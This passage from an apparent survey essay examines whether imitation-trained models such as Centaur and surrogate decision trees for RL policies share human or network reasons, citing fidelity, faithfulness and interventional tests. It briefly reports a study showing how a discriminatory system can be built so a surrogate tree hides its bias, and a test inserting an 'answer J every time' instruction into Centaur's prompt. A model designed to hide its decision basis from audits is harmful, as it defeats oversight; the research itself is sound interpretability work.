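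*APT* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why training allows this. If the image leaves at most ε of uncertainty about the instruction, measured as entropy, then the best policy that ignores the instruction has an average loss at most ε higher than the best policy that uses it. If one instruction is right 99% of the time in every scene and a single alternative is right 1% of the time, ε is 0.056 nats, so using the instruction can lower the average loss only slightly. In this case, the record consists almost entirely of A games.

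Some of the new remedies change the demonstration data. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, sideways if the book was free and in a different direction if another book lay on top. The demonstrations linked the sideways pull to a white background, and the robot often used it there even when this made the upper book fall. Its success rate rose from 44% to 84% after the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data. *GABRIL* (2025) instead adds records of where people looked and uses them to steer the network's attention during training. Costa-Gomes and Crawford used look-ups in a similar way, and both approaches have the same weakness, because people also look at things that don't affect their choice.

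Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, found a problem that more data can't fix. They trained a small network to correct a large robot policy, using moments when a human operator took over. The correction is the operator's action minus the policy's. If the operator moves the arm by 10 units where the policy would have moved it by 7, the correction is 3. Guo and colleagues prove that if the small network receives the policy's action as input, it can subtract that action exactly, so learning the correction is equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch, which a small network with few examples is badly suited to do.

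In a simulated test, the robot succeeded 57.5% of the time without corrections, 95% with a correcting network that did not see the policy's action, and 40% with one that did. The proof shows that the two learning problems are equivalent, but not that a network must fail at them, so the claim that seeing the action does harm rests on this experiment, which averaged only ten trials for each setting.

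Guo and colleagues note that some researchers reject the diagnosis of causal confusion and instead blame the change in situations once a policy acts on its own. Both explanations apply to the braking example, since the network relies on the wrong cue and that cue stops working because the network is now driving. Guo and colleagues call the problem a "standing hazard" of imitation learning under either diagnosis.

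A difference between the policy's decision rule and the player's may be harder to detect in chess. In the usual tests, the policy predicts one move at a time in games between people, so its own choices never change the positions it faces. Giving Otter the past moves raised its match rate by about five percentage points. Some of that gain could come from what the player was considering, such as a plan begun a few moves earlier, and some from signs of what kind of player is moving, which the player doesn't consider. To separate the two, researchers could give people and the policy the same position with different preceding moves and compare how much their choices change.

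## Whether the match survives a changed task: the dispute over Centaur

Centaur is a language model trained to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. Psychologists have changed the story around a task, the task itself, the instructions or the record of earlier choices, and checked whether Centaur still chose as people do. Its developers concluded that it captures human behaviour across many domains, but several critics think it mostly continues patterns in the record of earlier choices.

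### One model for 160 experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) took Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on their own dataset, Psych-101. The dataset contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments on learning, memory, decision-making and other subjects. The researchers wrote every experiment out as text. Each person's session begins with the instructions, followed by a record of what the person saw, which key they pressed and what they earned.

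Fine-tuning left Llama's own parameters unchanged and adjusted a small added set, equal to 0.15% of the original number. The training loss counted only the words that recorded people's choices, so Centaur learned to predict those choices rather than the surrounding text. Binz and colleagues trained it on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on tasks outside Psych-101.

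One of these was a new version of the two-step task. In the usual version, a player picks one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Some players repeat a ship choice that led to treasure. Others consider where each ship usually goes, so when a rare flight ends in treasure, they switch to the ship that usually flies to that planet. Psych-101 includes the spaceship version but not the new one, which has the same structure but uses magic carpets.

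The table gives average losses, so lower is better. Guessing evenly would score 0.69 with two options and 1.10 with three.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options with unknown rewards | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

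The cognitive models are readable theories that psychologists had built for particular tasks, and Centaur outperformed them in all but one of the familiar experiments. However, the models were at a disadvantage because Binz and colleagues gave each one a single set of parameters for all participants. Researchers usually fit such models to each person separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. For the new tasks, Binz and colleagues took the parameters from the most similar experiment in Psych-101. In the three-option task the cognitive model did little better than guessing, so it was easy to beat.

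The comparison with Llama is fairer, because both networks receive the same text. It shows that training on Psych-101 helped with tasks outside Psych-101, including one from a domain that Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), which applies Centaur to how programmers read code, takes this as evidence that Centaur carries regularities of behaviour from one task to another. This is reasonable, but the regularities could be as simple as a tendency to repeat a rewarded choice.

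### Predicting people and artificial players

In these tests Centaur predicted a real person's next choice from that person's earlier ones. Binz and colleagues also put Centaur in the participant's place in three tasks and fed its own choices back to it.

In one of them, participants have to predict how another player will act in four well-known economic games. The other player is either a person or an artificial agent whose choices have matching overall statistics. Centaur predicted the human players correctly 64% of the time and the artificial agents 35% of the time. People in the original study had also found the human players easier to predict. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives 64% as Centaur's accuracy across a series of experiments, but the figure belongs to this task alone.)

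This test of Centaur is the closest to the prediction rule, because it concerns a player's forecast of someone else. A failure that Centaur shares with people is also better evidence than a shared success, because a system that was only good at finding patterns should have predicted both kinds of player. If each forecast was a choice between two moves, 35% is worse than guessing, which suggests that Centaur made its forecasts as if the other player had human motives when it had none. But any model trained on human writing might do the same. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with people here but not with Llama, so the result doesn't show whether training on human choices contributed to the failure.

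In the two-step task, some of Centaur's simulated runs repeated whatever had paid off, some took account of where the ships usually fly, and some mixed the two strategies. People vary in the same way. A policy trained on a mix of players in game B would play Top half the time and match no individual player. Centaur can avoid this because its input includes its own earlier choices, so it can keep following the same strategy.

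### The comparison with brain activity

Binz and colleagues next asked whether Centaur's internal activity resembled people's. They used brain scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a linear formula that predicted the region's activity from Centaur's internal activity at the same point in the task, then tested it on held-back scans. Centaur's activity gave better predictions than Llama's at every layer. In a second set of scans, from five people reading sentences, Centaur's correlation was only 0.007 higher than Llama's, and the difference was not significant at any single layer.

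Training on choices alone brought Centaur's internal activity closer to brain data. But a brain region and a network can both respond to the same event, such as a reward, without processing it in the same way. Nobody changed Centaur's internal activity to see whether its choices changed.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tried to show that similarity to human brain activity is easy to obtain. They gave several general-purpose language models an example of activity in 14 brain regions during the task and asked them to write down the activity for each decision. The models' answers had an average correlation of up to 0.93 with the real scans, compared with a peak of about 0.37 for Centaur. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures measure different things. Some regions are more active than others throughout the task, so a model could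 score well on their measure by copying the example every time. Binz and colleagues analysed each region separately, so a prediction that never changed would have scored nothing.

### Using Centaur to find a readable model

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a theory, by a method called scientific regret minimisation. Kuperwajs and colleagues applied the same idea to four-in-a-row, using an accurate network to find what their readable model had missed, but they needed millions of games to train that network. Centaur was already trained, so Binz and colleagues could apply the method to an experiment with fewer than 100 participants.

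In that experiment, people saw which of two products each of four experts approved of, if any, and judged which product was better. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time when they approved of only one product. The researchers first prompted a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more approvals and use the best expert to break ties. The researchers turned this rule into a formal model and scored it with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises both poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

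The researchers then looked at the ten choices that Centaur predicted better than the rule by the widest margin. In each, the person had chosen the product with fewer approvals, apparently because a better expert had approved it. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two simpler ones. The first counts all approvals equally, and the second gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the best expert always outweighs the other three together. They fitted the second rule's share, σ, separately for each person.

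Suppose only the best expert approves of product A, and only the two worst approve of product B. Product A scores 1, and product B scores 0.375σ + 2(1 − σ). A person with σ = 0.8 tends to choose A, because B scores only 0.7, while a person with σ = 0.3 tends to choose B, which scores about 1.5. The new model is easy to read and scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur.

Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine simple rules instead of adding up the experts' ratings with weights, but the model can't show that. Averaging the two rules with σ = 0.5 gives the same scores as a weighted sum with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and every other value of σ also has an equivalent set of weights. The older model they rejected had fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the data count against those weights, not against weighted addition as a procedure. The two descriptions are weakly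 equivalent for every possible pair of products, so a closer match to people's choices could never show which procedure people use.

Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, used another language model, Qwen3, to make the revisions, giving it the current model's code and the choices that model had failed to predict. Starting from standard rules, Qwen3 reached an average score of 80.7 after five rounds, and its best model scored 71.7. The method finds better models quickly, but it looks only for models that predict choices, so its results are limited by what choices alone can show.

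### Taking the task away

Centaur receives a description of the task and a record of the participant's choices so far. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu tested which of these it relies on. Centaur still outperformed specialised cognitive models when they removed the task description, but on some other tasks it did worse than such models when they removed the record of choices.

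Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further on four tasks that Centaur had predicted especially well. In one of them, people decide whether to plant trees in two gardens, pressing I to accept a tree and J to reject it, and learn which kinds of tree grow well in each garden. Liu and Ding changed the text in three ways:

- **No instructions.** They deleted the description of the task and kept the record of trees, key presses and points.
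- **Only the keys.** They deleted everything except the sequence of keys the person had pressed.
- **A misleading instruction.** They kept the record but replaced the description with an order to answer J every time, whatever the rest of the text contained.

Centaur's predictions became significantly worse in every case. But without instructions, and even with the misleading instruction, it still predicted people's original choices better than the cognitive models did in all four tasks. With only the keys, it beat them in two. (Some press reports give the misleading instruction as "Choose Option A", which is not the wording Liu and Ding used.)

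Part of this is unsurprising. People's choices depend on their own earlier choices, as the choices-only network showed in Fintz and colleagues' four-door task. The record also reveals much about the task, since it includes what the person earned and sometimes what the other key would have earned. A model that worked out the task from the record would not need the instructions.

The result with the misleading instruction is harder to dismiss. A participant told always to press J would press J, because the instruction is a reason for the choice. If Centaur chose for the same reasons, replacing the instruction should have changed its choices completely and made its fit to the original human choices collapse, but the fit only declined. This is evidence against a shared mechanism, and it resembles causal confusion in robots that follow familiar visual cues instead of their instructions.

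This result would be stronger evidence if Centaur's prompt had not included the participant's earlier choices. The prompt began with an instruction to press J, followed by many trials in which the participant pressed I. Anyone asked to predict the participant's next choice would conclude that the participant was ignoring the instruction. Centaur was trained to make such predictions, so its answer was sensible as a forecast, even though it was a poor answer for a stand-in participant. A cleaner test would give people and Centaur the same new instruction before the first trial, with no earlier choices to copy, and compare their responses.

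### Letting Centaur continue from its own choices

A model that relies on a person's earlier choices to predict the next one should do worse when it has to generate those earlier choices itself. Suppose a player chooses option 1 for 55 trials, notices that it has stopped giving rewards, and chooses option 2 for the next 45. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first. If the same rule had to generate every choice after the first, it would pick option 1 each time.

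Namazova and colleagues ran this kind of test. Option 1 paid off 80% of the time and option 2 paid off 20% of the time for 50 trials, and then the chances swapped. People usually switch options within several trials of such a swap. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated learner, based on a standard theory, better than Llama did. When Centaur made its own choices, though, it switched only weakly. In some runs it stayed with option 1 throughout, and in others it moved between the options as if at random. Llama switched more convincingly. Because the learner was simulated, the precise gap matters less than the runs in which Centaur never switched.

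They also tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is not in Psych-101. Participants sort cards by a rule they have to discover, such as colour or shape, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur kept to old rules and abandoned correct ones far more often than people do. A specialised cognitive model was better than Centaur at both predicting people's choices and producing similar ones.

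The result of Namazova and colleagues' third test conflicts with one of Binz and colleagues' results. In the horizon task, the experimenter decides which of two options the player takes in the first four trials of each round. The player then makes either one or six free choices. People try the option that looks worse more often when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they can use what they learn in later choices. In Binz and colleagues' simulations, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points per choice, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's choices did not depend properly on how many were left, and did not improve over the six trials as people's do.

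The similar earnings don't settle the dispute, because a player can earn the right amount without exploring at the right times. The disagreement about exploration is more serious. Binz and colleagues fitted a measure of how much each player valued information, while Namazova and colleagues directly measured how often players chose the better option. Until someone applies both measures to the same runs, the horizon task provides weak support for either side.

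These failures matter even if one cares only about behaviour. Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to try out experiments before recruiting people, which requires it to produce human behaviour from the start. Namazova and colleagues accept that a simulator need not work the way people do, but conclude that Centaur is not yet reliable enough to serve as a simulator.

### Missing human limits

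*Centaur: A model without a theory*, by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues, makes three objections to Centaur. Nobody had tested it severely on the effects that matter most to psychological theory. It lacks basic human limits, so simple changes to an experiment make it behave implausibly. Even if it behaved like a person, psychologists would not have learned why people behave that way.

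O'Grady (2025) describes two of the group's tests in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news article in *Science*. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven. It could also be made to give a reaction time of one millisecond, which is impossible for a person. Regardless of mechanism, both results are failures to predict human behaviour. They also suggest that Centaur's choices are not subject to the limits that shape many human ones.

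The memory test is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems, because Centaur can look back at the whole text and people in memory experiments can't. A person who could still see the digits could also copy out 256 of them. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out more generally that the people in Psych-101 did the original experiments, many of which used pictures or strict timing, while Centaur received written versions that its developers had not given to people. A difference in behaviour may therefore come from a different mechanism or a different task. In a go/no-go task, for example, people must respond quickly to some signals and hold back at others, and a written description removes the time pressure.

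Binz and colleagues found that people took longer over choices where Centaur's probabilities were more evenly spread, and that these probabilities accounted for response times better than Llama's or the cognitive models' did. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this follows from predicting choices well, since people are slower when they are undecided. They are right that the result is no evidence of how Centaur works, because Centaur does about as much computing for an easy choice as for a hard one. The search model for four-in-a-row, by contrast, takes more steps over some moves than others, and the number of steps helped to predict thinking time.

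Binz's group had already conceded much of the objection about theory. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* says that highly predictive models "offer limited insight into the underlying cognitive mechanisms", and uses Centaur as a guide to improve readable models. The example of judgements about the experts' ratings shows that this can work, although what psychologists learned came from the readable model.

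Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur could not become a theory of the mind in any case, because a theory has to rule things out. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but Centaur could have learned that pattern if the data had contained it. This point is fair, but it applies to the training method rather than to the model that training produced. Orr and colleagues also calculate that Centaur has 7,000 parameters for every human choice in the data. Fine-tuning adjusted only 0.15% of that number, or about ten per choice.

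### Judging the mechanism from the design

Two of the critiques try to determine what Centaur is from how it is built. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, imagine a demon, named after Zenon Pylyshyn, that can identify the procedure an agent uses in any experiment. People use different procedures for a memory test and a gambling task. They argue that Centaur always uses the same one, reading text and producing the next word or symbol, so the demon would find no difference between its procedures in any two of the 160 experiments. On this account, Centaur continues a story about someone taking part in an experiment rather than taking part itself.

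The comparison with a reader is apt and explains the result with the misleading instruction. But the argument depends on describing people and Centaur at different levels. One could also say that a person does the same thing in every experiment, taking in signals and moving a finger. Pylyshyn himself distinguished a system's basic operations from the procedures built out of them. Centaur's basic operations are the same in every task, but it may have learned different procedures for different tasks, and only examining its internal activity could show whether it has.

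Da Pelo and colleagues put a number on Centaur's cognitive plausibility, using the two-step task. Their scale runs from 0 to 1, and Centaur scores 0.42:

| Part of the score | Weight | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Works by the mechanisms that theories of the task require | 50% | 0.17 |
| Covers many kinds of ability | 25% | 0.37 |
| Matches human performance | 25% | 0.96 |

The first part depends on four requirements. Centaur meets one, because it keeps earlier events available until the reward arrives. It fails the requirement for a limited memory, which is hard to dispute. Da Pelo and colleagues concluded from Centaur's design that it also fails the other two. They say it doesn't learn from each reward, because its parameters don't change during the task, and doesn't work out a ship's value from where the ship usually flies, because it has no explicit component that stores the chances of each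 flight.

Those verdicts assume an answer to the question in dispute. A network can adjust its choices to new rewards without changing its parameters, since the rewards are in its input text. It might also represent the flight chances in a form nobody has looked for. If Centaur met both requirements, the same formula would give it about 0.75. Da Pelo and colleagues varied the weights by 30% and found scores between 0.32 and 0.51, so the verdicts affect the result far more than the weights do.

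They also argue that Centaur's fit to people is unexceptional, because general-purpose language models came close to it without training on Psych-101. The best of these, Llama 4 Maverick, had an estimated loss of 0.54 in the two-step task, against Centaur's 0.51. But those models had received a file that listed which aliens would hand over treasure on each trial. When the researchers removed the current trial's rewards from the file, Llama 4 Maverick's loss rose to 0.67, close to the 0.69 expected from guessing. People never had that information, so the near match is poor evidence that general-purpose models predict people as well as Centaur does.

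Binz and colleagues propose to examine Centaur's internal representations to form hypotheses about people. That work could also test Da Pelo and colleagues' conclusion about the two-step task. If Centaur represents where each ship usually flies, researchers could change that representation without changing the text and see whether Centaur switches ships.

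## What a surrogate tree can and cannot establish

To change what a network represents, researchers need access to its internal activity and some idea of where to look. Fitting a decision tree to the network's choices and reading the tree is much easier. Anyone can see why the tree produces a given choice by following its tests from the top down, but it is harder to establish whether the network made that choice for the same reason.

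### Growing a tree

The analyst starts with a collection of situations, describes each one by a list of features, such as the payoffs in a game, and records what the policy chooses. The standard algorithm, CART, then looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates the different choices. Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, describe how it searches through the features and possible thresholds ("Is this payoff at least 5?") and keeps the question that leaves the purest groups. The usual measure is the Gini impurity of a group,

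1 − Σ p(a)²,

where p(a) is the share of the group's situations in which the policy chose option a. The impurity is 0 if the policy made the same choice every time and 0.5 if it divided its choices evenly between two options. After the first split, the algorithm splits each of the two groups in the same way, and so on.

If nothing stops it, the algorithm continues until every group contains only one choice. The resulting tree is usually large and reflects coincidences in the record. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, grow a tree of this kind and then repeatedly prune the branches that contribute least to its accuracy for their size. This produces a series of smaller and smaller trees, and they pick one that is accurate and small enough to read. What the final tree leaves out therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice.

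Researchers have fitted trees to networks since at least the 1990s, when Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced an algorithm called TREPAN. An ordinary tree runs short of data as it grows, because each split divides the data among more branches. TREPAN avoids this by generating new situations that would reach a given branch and running the network on them. It uses at least 1,000 situations to choose each split.

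Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks, including the diagnosis of heart disease. The trees had at most 15 questions and agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. For heart disease, the tree's diagnoses were right 81.8% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the network and 71.0% for a tree that a standard algorithm grew directly from the patients' records. A tree extracted from a network can thus be more accurate than one grown from the original data.

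The made-up situations can also help reveal a network's reasons, because TREPAN draws the value of each feature separately and so gives the network combinations that never occur in the record. For the driving network that brakes when a dashboard light is on, some of these situations would combine the light with an empty road, and the network would still brake. But TREPAN can vary only the features on the analyst's list.

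### Trees that have to play

A tree that diagnoses patients doesn't affect which patient comes next, but a tree that plays a game partly determines the situations it will face. Its mistakes may lead to situations that the network rarely reached, which is also a problem for behavioural cloning. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, dealt with this in an algorithm called VIPER:

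1. The network plays some games, and the algorithm records each situation with the network's choice.
2. The algorithm fits a tree to a sample of the record in which costly situations appear more often.
3. The tree plays some games. The algorithm adds the situations it reaches to the record, with the choice that the network would have made in each.
4. After many repetitions of steps 2 and 3, the algorithm keeps the tree that performed best.

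VIPER gives more weight to situations where a wrong choice would do a lot of harm. The weight is the value of following the network from that point, minus the value of making the worst available move first and then following the network.

Bastani and colleagues show why the weights matter with an example that is essentially a corridor. The network walks left and, just before the end, turns into a side passage that leads to a prize. An almost equal prize lies at the right-hand end. A policy that always walks left matches the network at every step except the turning, so it gets nothing. A policy that always walks right gets nearly the full prize, although it disagrees with the network almost everywhere.

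On Pong, the early Atari tennis game, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final choices) that won by 21 points, the maximum, as the network did. An older method, which treats all disagreements with the network as equally bad, needed 7,967 nodes to do as well.

These weights help find a small tree that plays well, which is a different aim from finding out how the network decides. For a player who predicts the opponent correctly, a wrong choice lowers the payoff by 4 in game A but by only 2 in game B. VIPER would therefore give each A game twice the weight of each B game, although only the B games can distinguish the prediction rule from the averaging rule.

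A computer can also check a tree far more easily than a network. In a simplified Pong played against a wall, VIPER's 31-node tree played perfectly in the trials. But a program that checks logical formulas found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree and proved that the new version never loses. The network had not made this mistake, but they had no way of knowing whether it made others. The proof is valuable to someone who will use the tree in place of the network, but it doesn't apply to the network.

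*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the trees produced by VIPER and similar methods will play badly if trees can't approximate the network well. A tree may also become too large to explain anything. Bastani and colleagues' tree for a simulated running robot scored close to the network, but it had 9,757 nodes.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of test situations in which it chooses as the policy does. Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, write it as

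fidelity = (1/|S|) Σ 1{tree(s) = policy(s)},

where S is the set of test situations and the term in the sum is 1 when the two choices are the same and 0 when they differ. It is the same calculation as a behavioural match, with the policy in place of the person.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the process that produced the choice. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which concerns robots that write out their reasoning before they act, distinguishes two standards of faithfulness. Researchers can assess behavioural faithfulness from recorded reasoning and actions. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the written steps to help cause the action, so researchers have to change the steps and see whether the action changes. A surrogate tree can't meet the mechanistic standard in the same way, because the network never uses the tree. At best, the tree's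 questions correspond to things that affect the network's choices.

A tree that matches a policy on every possible input establishes much more than one that matches it only on a test set. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a method that converts a forest, a large set of trees whose outputs are combined, into one tree that gives the same answer for every input. The single tree doesn't combine any outputs, so it is only weakly equivalent to the forest. But any change to the input that alters the forest's choice also alters the tree's, so they share their reasons in the sense used here. Neural networks can rarely be converted this way, and a high score on a test set doesn't provide the same guarantee.

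### A tree with the wrong reason

Suppose a policy follows the prediction rule, and an analyst records its choices in 95 A games and 5 B games. The policy chooses Top 95 times and Bottom 5 times, so the impurity of the whole record is 1 − 0.95² − 0.05² = 0.095.

If the analyst lists only the player's own payoffs as features, the algorithm can't split the record, because those payoffs are the same in both games. The tree is then a single instruction, "always Top", with 95% fidelity. The policy uses the opponent's payoffs in every game, including the 95 in which the tree predicts its move correctly, but an analyst who trusted the fidelity figure would conclude that the policy ignores the opponent.

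If the analyst adds the opponent's payoffs to the list, the algorithm can ask whether the opponent does better with Left. This separates the two kinds of game completely, reduces the impurity to zero and gives a tree with 100% fidelity. (An analyst who wanted the smallest possible tree might still prune it back to "always Top", at a cost of five percentage points.)

Even 100% fidelity doesn't show that the policy uses the opponent's payoffs. Suppose the experimenters displayed every A game with a white border and every B game with a grey one. A policy that chose Top for white and Bottom for grey would produce the same record. If the analyst listed both features, they would reduce the impurity equally, and the data would give the algorithm no basis for choosing between them. If the analyst listed only the payoffs, the tree would split on the payoffs even if the policy used the border colour.

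An intervention can distinguish the two policies by changing the border and leaving the payoffs alone, or the reverse:

| Payoffs | Border | Policy that uses the payoffs | Policy that uses the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | White | Top | Top |
| Game B | Grey | Bottom | Bottom |
| Game A | Grey | Top | Bottom |
| Game B | White | Bottom | Top |

The record contains only the first two rows. An analyst who can run the policy on new inputs can identify it by testing just one of the other rows. That test wouldn't show whether a policy that uses the payoffs works out the opponent's move or merely looks up the answer. Finding that out may require interventions inside the network.

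Pong has something similar to the border, because the opponent's paddle tends to follow the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a network that easily beat its opponent. Maps of which parts of the screen mattered to the network highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that it was aiming the ball past the opponent. But when the researchers hid the opponent, the network could no longer return the ball. A player who watched only the ball would have had no trouble, so the network had apparently been using the other paddle to judge where the ball was. Hiding the paddle may also have disrupted the network in other ways, since it produces a screen unlike any in training.

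VIPER's tree for Pong could not have revealed a dependence on the opponent's paddle. The network saw the whole screen, but Bastani and colleagues gave the tree only seven numbers, for the position and velocity of the ball and the position and motion of the player's own paddle. The network may not have relied on the opponent's paddle, but the tree would have looked equally sensible if it had.

Sometimes two features coincide in every legal situation. In *Extracting tactics learned from self-play in general games*, Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues (2023) fitted trees to policies for 43 board games. They give the example of a chess pawn, which can move diagonally only to capture. Apart from the rare *en passant* capture, "the pawn moves diagonally" and "the pawn moves diagonally onto an enemy piece" are true of exactly the same moves, so it is arbitrary which of them appears in a tree. In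 Breakthrough, pawns may also move diagonally onto empty squares, so the first feature can be true without the second.

Other features occur together only because of how a policy plays. In noughts and crosses, the players that Soemers and colleagues used almost always opened in the centre, so few recorded games had any other opening. An analyst can break such a link by starting the policy from positions it would not have reached.

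### From the tree to the people

An analyst who uses a tree fitted to an imitation policy to learn about people has to allow for two sets of errors: the tree's errors in matching the policy and the policy's errors in matching people. If the tree matches the policy in 95 of 100 situations, and the policy matches people in 55 of the 100, the tree differs from the policy in five. If the policy matched people in all five, the tree matches people in only 50 situations. If the policy was wrong in all five and the tree is right each time, the tree matches people in 60. The tree's agreement with people must therefore lie between 50% and 60%.

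With a fidelity of 80%, the range would be 35% to 75%. The calculation also requires measuring fidelity and the human match in the same situations, so an analyst could not combine fidelity in ordinary positions with the human match in difficult ones this way.

A surrogate tree can closely match both a policy and people without showing that they share the same reasons. Suppose people follow the prediction rule in the 95 A games and 5 B games, while the policy follows the averaging rule. The tree "always Top" then matches the policy 100% of the time and people 95% of the time, but people take the opponent into account in every game, and neither the tree nor the policy ever does.

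### Testing a tree's features on the network

Researchers often report only fidelity. Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, also asked whether their surrogate was "getting the right answer for the wrong reason". For each of 13 Atari games, they trained a network to score points rather than to imitate human play. The networks took in raw pixels, so a program divided each frame into sprites (connected patches of one colour, such as a ball or a paddle) and recorded their positions and velocities. They then fitted a tree that predicted the network's next action from the sprites.

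The trees' fidelity on new games that began after a slightly different delay ranged from 58% in Boxing to 99.9% in Kung Fu Master. In another version of the experiment, each action had a 25% chance of being replaced by a repeat of the previous one, which made the games more varied. In Seaquest, fidelity on new games was 99% without these repeats and 72.6% with them. Much of the agreement in the original version may therefore have come from testing on games nearly identical to those used to build the tree.

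To test the features, Sieusahai and Guzdial ranked the sprites in a frame by how much they contributed to the surrogate's prediction. They replaced the positions and velocities of the top 10% with values from other frames. They used only the surrogate to choose these values, picking those that most weakened its original prediction. They then ran the network on the altered frame. Across 200 frames per game, the network changed its action 72% of the time on average.

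| Game | Fidelity on new games | Fidelity with random repeats | Network changed its action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kung Fu Master | 99.9% | 85.5% | 73.6% |
| Seaquest | 99.0% | 72.6% | 76.8% |
| Ms Pacman | 97.4% | 98.5% | 94.6% |
| Asterix | 95.7% | 66.9% | 40.6% |
| Pong | 90.0% | 83.6% | 92.8% |
| Boxing | 58.0% | 76.2% | 86.0% |

This intervention supports the claim that the sprites matter to the network, but how strongly is unclear, because Sieusahai and Guzdial did not report what happens when they alter sprites that the surrogate ranks as unimportant. A network that reacts to almost any disturbance would also change its action often. The Boxing results give some reason to suspect that the network reacts this way, since the tree predicted it poorly in that game but it still changed its action 86% of the time. The test also counted any change of action as a success, whether or not it was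 the change the surrogate predicted.

This test used a set of 100 trees as the surrogate, not the single tree that a person would read. Sieusahai and Guzdial doubt that this matters, because the single tree had predicted the network about equally well. But predicting the network equally well doesn't show that two surrogates rely on the same features, which was the reason for doing the test.

They illustrate the tree for Breakout by its first three levels, which mostly concern the paddle, but an important question may appear much further down. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024) reports that someone could design a discriminatory decision system so that, in a tree fitted to it, the question revealing the discrimination appeared below the first levels, where the researchers had expected to find it. This was easier when the system discriminated against only part of the disadvantaged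 group. The same can happen without any intent to deceive, because CART puts the questions that sort the most cases first. A cause that matters only in rare situations, such as the opponent's payoffs in a record with few B games, therefore tends to end up near the bottom or disappear in pruning.

### Choosing situations by their causes

Qian and colleagues decide which situations to build the tree from by using the Shapley value to measure each feature's influence. The Shapley value comes from the theory of how to divide a team's winnings among its members. To find a feature's share of a choice, they add the feature to every possible combination of the other features and average the resulting changes in the policy's output.

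Qian and colleagues worked with two Atari games, Ms Pacman and RoadRunner. Part of the network compresses the screen into 16 numbers, which are the features. For each situation in 1,000 recorded games, they calculated the Shapley values of all 16 features. They then grouped situations with similar values, making one group for each possible action. For each pair of groups, they found a situation about equally far from both centres, where the network's choice should be close to changing. They recorded what the network chose there and fitted a tree to those choices. Ms Pacman has 9 actions and 36 pairs, so its trees were fitted to only 36 situations.

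A Shapley value sounds like a measure of cause, but that depends on how the calculation treats missing features. Qian and colleagues fill them in with values that usually accompany the known ones. Consider the policy that looks only at the border, in a B game. With no information, the chance that it chooses Bottom is 0.05, the share of B games. If we know either the border or the payoffs, the chance rises to 1, because grey borders and B payoffs always occur together. Averaged over the two orders in which we could learn them, each feature gets

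½ × (1 − 0.05) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.475.

The payoffs receive the same credit as the border, although changing the payoffs would not affect the policy. Filling in the missing feature independently of the known one would give the payoffs no credit, but would require running the policy on combinations that never occur in the record.

The results show that fidelity can be a poor guide to how well a surrogate plays, in practice as well as in Bastani and colleagues' corridor. In RoadRunner, one tree scored more points than the network it was fitted to but agreed with it only 54.7% of the time. In Ms Pacman, a logistic regression surrogate had 82.9% fidelity but played poorly.

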